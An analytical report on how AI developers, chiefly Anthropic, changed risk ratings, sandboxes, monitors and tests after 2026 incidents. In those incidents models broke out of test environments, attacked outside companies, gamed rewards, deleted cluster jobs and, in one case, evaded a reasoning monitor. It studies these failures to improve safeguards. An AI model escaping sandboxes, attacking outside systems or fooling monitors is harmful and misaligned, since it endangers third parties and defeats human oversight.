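Whether the break-in was misalignment depends on what Gemini was responding to. If it had good reason to think that the systems were part of the exercise, it was doing what the test asked. Anthropic said something similar about Claude in July but withdrew the claim after further tests. Google may be right about Gemini, but its statement, as reported, included no test results that would let another developer check. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the events highlighted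 the importance of training models to act responsibly. She may have meant that Gemini stopped because it was trained well. If so, a developer that trains its models differently can't assume that they would stop too.

Meta stressed that its model had not escaped from a secure environment. That is a fair objection to equating the case with the Hugging Face breach. It helps explain how the model got online, but not why it then hacked another company. It also won't reassure a developer worried about its own test environments, since it means Meta's environment wasn't secure.

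### Why a developer might stress the differences

Some differences between incidents matter, and a developer that ignored them would waste effort. Anthropic needed to close open connections and OpenAI needed to deal with a software flaw, so neither could simply copy the other's repairs.

Early statements also rest on partial analysis. Anthropic published its July account a week after it began looking, and the reruns and other tests took about six weeks more. Waiting for them would have left other developers without a useful warning, but Anthropic could have published the same facts in July and left the explanation open. That would have been better for its competitors. A developer that accepted the July explanation had reason to check its test machines but much less reason to test its models for recklessness.

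Anthropic also did nearly the opposite of distancing itself in July, when it searched its own records because of OpenAI's breach and urged other developers to do similar reviews. The doubtful comparison came later, in a public statement that customers and regulators would also read. Such statements are therefore poor evidence of how seriously a company takes a peer's incident in private.

Anthropic publicly corrected its July explanation and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and to records beyond those of the incidents. Few people would know that the July explanation was wrong if Anthropic hadn't published the evidence against it.

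### A test of resemblance

Three questions help check a developer's claim that its situation differs from a peer's. Could the same cause operate at this developer? Does the developer rely on the same safeguard? Would it notice a failure by the same means? If the answer to any of these is yes, the incident is worth examining.

In July, Anthropic claimed that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. The two companies' models had reached the internet in different ways, but both companies had reported that their models attacked outside organisations while trying to complete a test, so at least that part of the cause could operate at both. Both had also switched off or reduced the usual safeguards to measure what their models could do, and relied on the test environment to contain them. Anyone could have made both comparisons on 30 July from the companies' own statements.

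Whether the companies would notice such an attack could not be judged until OpenAI's August report. OpenAI's alarm had come eight days late and Anthropic had found its break-ins only in old records, so neither company had a reliable way to catch an attack while it was happening. Each company's incident was therefore relevant to the other, even though the differences Anthropic listed were a reason to make different repairs.

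The same questions apply when OpenAI considers the Mythos 5 case, in which a test machine was left online by mistake. The case would have fooled one of Anthropic's monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI relies partly on monitors of that kind. OpenAI therefore has a reason to test its monitors, even if it reasonably believes it would never leave a test machine online by mistake.

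These questions don't show how far a developer should change its estimate, and "could" is an easy standard to meet, so a nervous reader may answer yes to everything. Naming the specific system that would fail helps rule out some incidents. For example, Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police because Anthropic had it performing tasks on live web pages. A developer that uses only offline copies of web pages for this work could set the incident aside, but only after checking that the copies really are offline, since Anthropic had wrongly believed that its cybersecurity tests were.

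## How peer incidents change risk ratings, tests and priorities

If a developer decides that a peer's incident could happen in its own systems, it can raise its risk rating, change its tests and safeguards, or move staff from other work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed its rating, tests and safeguards, and it seems to have explained its reasons more fully than any other developer. But within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had also found break-ins by its own models, and either discovery, or both, may have prompted much of what it did afterwards.

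### Anthropic's rating for misalignment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, three days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic based its risk rating mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated "very low". It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the new model's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

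Three days is hardly enough time to redo a risk assessment, so the card is weak evidence that Anthropic dismissed the breach. It shows only that the breach had not changed the published rating by the day Anthropic identified three break-ins of its own.

Anthropic changed the rating on 14 August, in its second Risk Report, and kept the new rating for later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" and attributes this to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The Risk Report officially covered events only up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so Anthropic went beyond its own cut-off date to take these disclosures into account.

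It is less clear which disclosures Anthropic meant. By 14 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had all disclosed incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, concluded that the British tests were the main cause of the change. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed it to incidents involving its own models. If both are right, Anthropic was mostly responding to its own models' behaviour, although some of that behaviour took place at another organisation. OpenAI's breach also fits the wording and may have contributed, but the other incidents are enough to explain the change.

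Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) took this to mean the company had raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. But news that makes a company less sure of its safety argument is a kind of evidence. Suppose a company puts its risk at 0.1% if its argument is sound and 2% if it has a serious flaw. If the company is 98% sure of the argument, its overall estimate is about 0.14%. If some break-ins reduce its confidence to 90%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.29%, although no step of the argument has changed.

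Anthropic's Risk Report relies partly on the claim that the company's monitoring would have revealed seriously misaligned behaviour. thezvi (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had overlooked the break-ins in its own test records until events at OpenAI prompted it to check. He thought this much uncertainty justified a rating of "low" even for someone who accepted Anthropic's main claims.

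Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of the decision. The company had let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal messages and documents and review the draft report, and The Next Web quotes the review's finding that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

The two labels are also so close that Anthropic has mixed them up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the detailed section. The August change was the smallest the company could make without adding a new label.

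### Pauses, safeguards and new tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes what the company had changed since the incidents and explains what prompted some of those changes.

| Change at Anthropic | When | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Search of old test records | July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Pause in cybersecurity tests | July and August | The recent incidents involving Claude |
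| Sandboxes that are harder to break out of | August | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Real-time monitoring and clearer limits in the instructions | August | Its own incidents |
| Rules for outside testers | August | Incidents in outside testers' systems |
| Simulated break-ins as a test of new models | August and September | Its own incidents, the British case and the Hugging Face breach |
| About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | From April | Growing exposure, before any of these disclosures |

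Anthropic's work on its sandbox is the clearest case of learning from a peer. Its own incidents had shown that it relied on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment, and that those settings could be wrong. But OpenAI's models had needed to break out of a closed sandbox, which Claude had never needed to do, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure made clear it should strengthen the sandbox itself. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out so that staff could close them.

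Anthropic also used OpenAI's breach to study its own training. It suspected that models become reckless when they learn in environments that reward cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such environments and placed it in simulated scenarios that drew on the Hugging Face breach and the British case. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when the program grading it would reward this. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the suspicion, but another AI model made up the result of every action, so it is uncertain how the models would behave on real systems.

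Anthropic's pre-release tests now cover that summer's incidents. The company admitted that it had never before tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no permitted solution. It expects that other gaps remain.

It can be hard to trace a lesson to one source. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep models offline by default, to have the model try to escape under supervision before the real test begins, and to tell it what it should not do instead of what it supposedly can't do. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution. The last rule could have come from OpenAI's test or from Anthropic's own cases, since both involved tasks that the models couldn't complete.

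After the incidents, Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in its riskier environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, with a new monitor that could stop escape attempts.

#### The work that began in April

The most dramatic measure in Anthropic's post, the move of about 150 engineers, began in early April, more than three months before OpenAI's disclosure, so it wasn't a reaction to the breach. The security team had concluded that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-equipped thieves and that the company was using AI agents on a scale its controls couldn't handle. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

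In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back into use only after fixing them. The freeze, too, was a response to Anthropic's own experience. In February, staff had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards.

The April effort also shows that a company can miss dangers when it relies on its own judgement of where they lie. Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It turned its attention to them only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

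### Other developers and outside testers

OpenAI also made large changes, but mainly because of its own incidents. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published anything that links a change in their risk estimates or safeguards to OpenAI's breach. This is only weak evidence that they ignored it, because Google did not disclose its own three break-ins for weeks and could also have made changes without announcing them.

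In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. After July, METR also began investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving models open internet access. Anthropic now wants to discuss such access with outside testers before they evaluate an unreleased model, and to check whether anyone could reliably notice and stop a model that went beyond its task. If Anthropic and AISI had checked this before the July tests, they might have seen that the tests depended on staff noticing unusual data traffic after the fact.

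### Misuse at other developers

Cases of misuse seem to have had less effect on competitors. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. No other developer seems to have said that this report led it to change its risk rating or search its records, as Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own.

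A smaller reaction may have been right. Large developers already find criminals and spies among their own users, so they had less to learn from another case at a competitor than from the first agents to leave a test and attack an outside company. Other developers can also use a misuse report to learn which attackers to look for, and may do so without changing their estimate of the general risk.

Anthropic has changed its practices because of misuse on its own systems. It plans to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers whose current agreements say it keeps none. According to ai.rud.is, no single request from several attackers using stolen accounts had looked harmful, so Anthropic caught them only by looking across many requests over time.

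Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also warns that attackers with few resources can now work faster and on more targets at every stage of an attack. Anthropic thinks this is a greater danger than the more spectacular misuse that worries many commentators, AI that discovers new security flaws in large numbers. If so, a developer that responds to the Hugging Face breach by watching its users only for attempts to find unknown software flaws would miss most of the harm.

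### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its own safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

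A clause like OpenAI's is about marginal risk, whereas a developer that learns from a competitor's failure will usually strengthen its own safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may prefer the response that saves it money. The Hugging Face breach happened in a test, not through a release, so such a clause at another company would not have applied to it.

Proposals to slow down together also depend on rivals' conduct. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished one company putting safety before speed from "coordinated pacing", in which developers and governments agree on limits that others can check. It supported a lawful and verifiable arrangement of that kind. A developer could join one because it fears a race with its competitors, even if it had learned nothing about its own models from their incidents.

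### Whether the suspected exposure was real

A developer that takes a peer's incident too seriously will tend to look for problems it doesn't have. But OpenAI's disclosure justified a search, because Anthropic correctly suspected that some of its own tests had been online, and other customers of Irregular turned out to have had the same problem.

The case for stronger sandboxes was less certain at first. Anthropic ran monitors over records of its recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It found only faulty settings, which models had used without compromising any outside system. But the September system card reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this low in severity, and it was far less serious than the Hugging Face breach, but it was the kind of failure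 OpenAI had warned about. In later tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable, though it could not complete the tasks any other way.

These findings justify the searches and repairs, but they can't confirm any particular estimate of how likely a fault was. If a company became 90% sure of a fault based on weak evidence, it gave that evidence too much weight, even if it then found a fault.

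### Whether effort left larger risks

A vivid incident could also draw attention away from a less striking but greater danger. The same Risk Report in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating contains an example.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people used the platforms in those eleven months and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker.

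Someone had applied a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off the filters and the log of what they would have caught, so the failure set off no alarms. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

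The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on one AI model's ability to recognise dangerous biology. Anthropic also wrote that, given the discovery, other similar failures were more likely. It corrected its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

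The break-ins and the filter failure each raised a rating by one step, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have cared only about the incidents in the news. The break-ins also can't have delayed the repair, because Anthropic had already turned the filters on in April. There is no clear sign that it neglected biology afterwards either, since it released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

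The summer's incidents could also have drawn attention away from the theft of model weights. Anthropic had already reduced the number of accounts with access to the weights during its April effort, and in August it promised more general security work. But it doesn't publish how many people work on each risk, so outsiders can't rule out that it moved staff away from this one. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections for the weights still don't cover attacks by the most capable governments. That gap existed before July, and Anthropic says no frontier developer has closed it.

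The Next Web wrote that most coverage had led with the misalignment rating, though it considered the missing filters the most serious thing in the report. Other developers may also have paid less attention to the filters. Anthropic disclosed the failure partly to prompt them to check their own contractor platforms. The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable, but that was within days of the Risk Report, which is too soon to judge. Still, a developer that searched its test records after the Hugging Face breach but never checked its contractors' filters would be giving too little weight to the incident with the potentially far worse outcome.

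### Whether concern faded

December 2026 is about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too early to expect companies' reactions to fade much, even if they were reacting only to publicity. Firms that a hurricane had narrowly missed kept building up cash for four quarters. After five months, the simple learning rule at its faster setting would still estimate the example's 2% monthly risk at about 7%.

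Anthropic's response doesn't seem to have faded by the end of October. It kept the higher rating when it released Mythos 5.1, and it was still publishing new analysis of the British case late that month. It had restarted its cybersecurity tests, but only after adding the new monitors and rules, so the restart doesn't suggest that it had lost interest.

Anthropic's next Risk Report will be more informative. It should appear between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, given the planned interval of three to six months. If the rating returns to "very low", the reasons for the change will matter more than the rating itself. METR's investigation or a year of better monitoring could justify a lower estimate, but a few months without incidents could not. Some of the changes, such as the monitors that block escape attempts, should stay in place after people forget the incidents, as long as nobody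 turns them off to save time or money.

### The case that the response was exaggerated

AI Central, a newsletter, argued in October 2026 that the alarm was far out of proportion to the incidents. It compared news coverage of AI failures to coverage of plane crashes, which is dramatic and leaves out the flights that land safely. It wrote that the incidents were minor when examined one at a time. For example, a spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police before anyone read it.

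Anthropic's own findings support this view better than the newsletter's examples do. The company searched about 481 million records and found only four incidents of comparable severity, all from tests by a single supplier. The models ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It even thought its arguments still supported the old rating. Someone could reasonably conclude that a mistake in a few tests had led Anthropic to doubt a sound assessment of everything else.

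But in most of those records a model had little chance to attack anyone. Models misbehaved far more often when they had, or seemed to have, a live connection and a hard task, as in AISI's tests and Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Those conditions will become more common outside tests as companies give agents more access to real systems.

A record without incidents is also less reassuring if little of the activity was monitored. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents behind the higher rating took place. The Risk Report also describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on one of the company's sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic learned of this only because of the damage, since its monitoring did not cover the employee who had started the agent.

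AI Central's complaint is more convincing about journalists and politicians, its main targets, than about developers. Anthropic raised its rating by one step and stopped some tests and training for a few weeks. Some of its critics wanted much more. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether it would commit to safeguards that guarantee no recurrence. No developer could honestly give such a guarantee, but Anthropic could say how often it expects another break-in.
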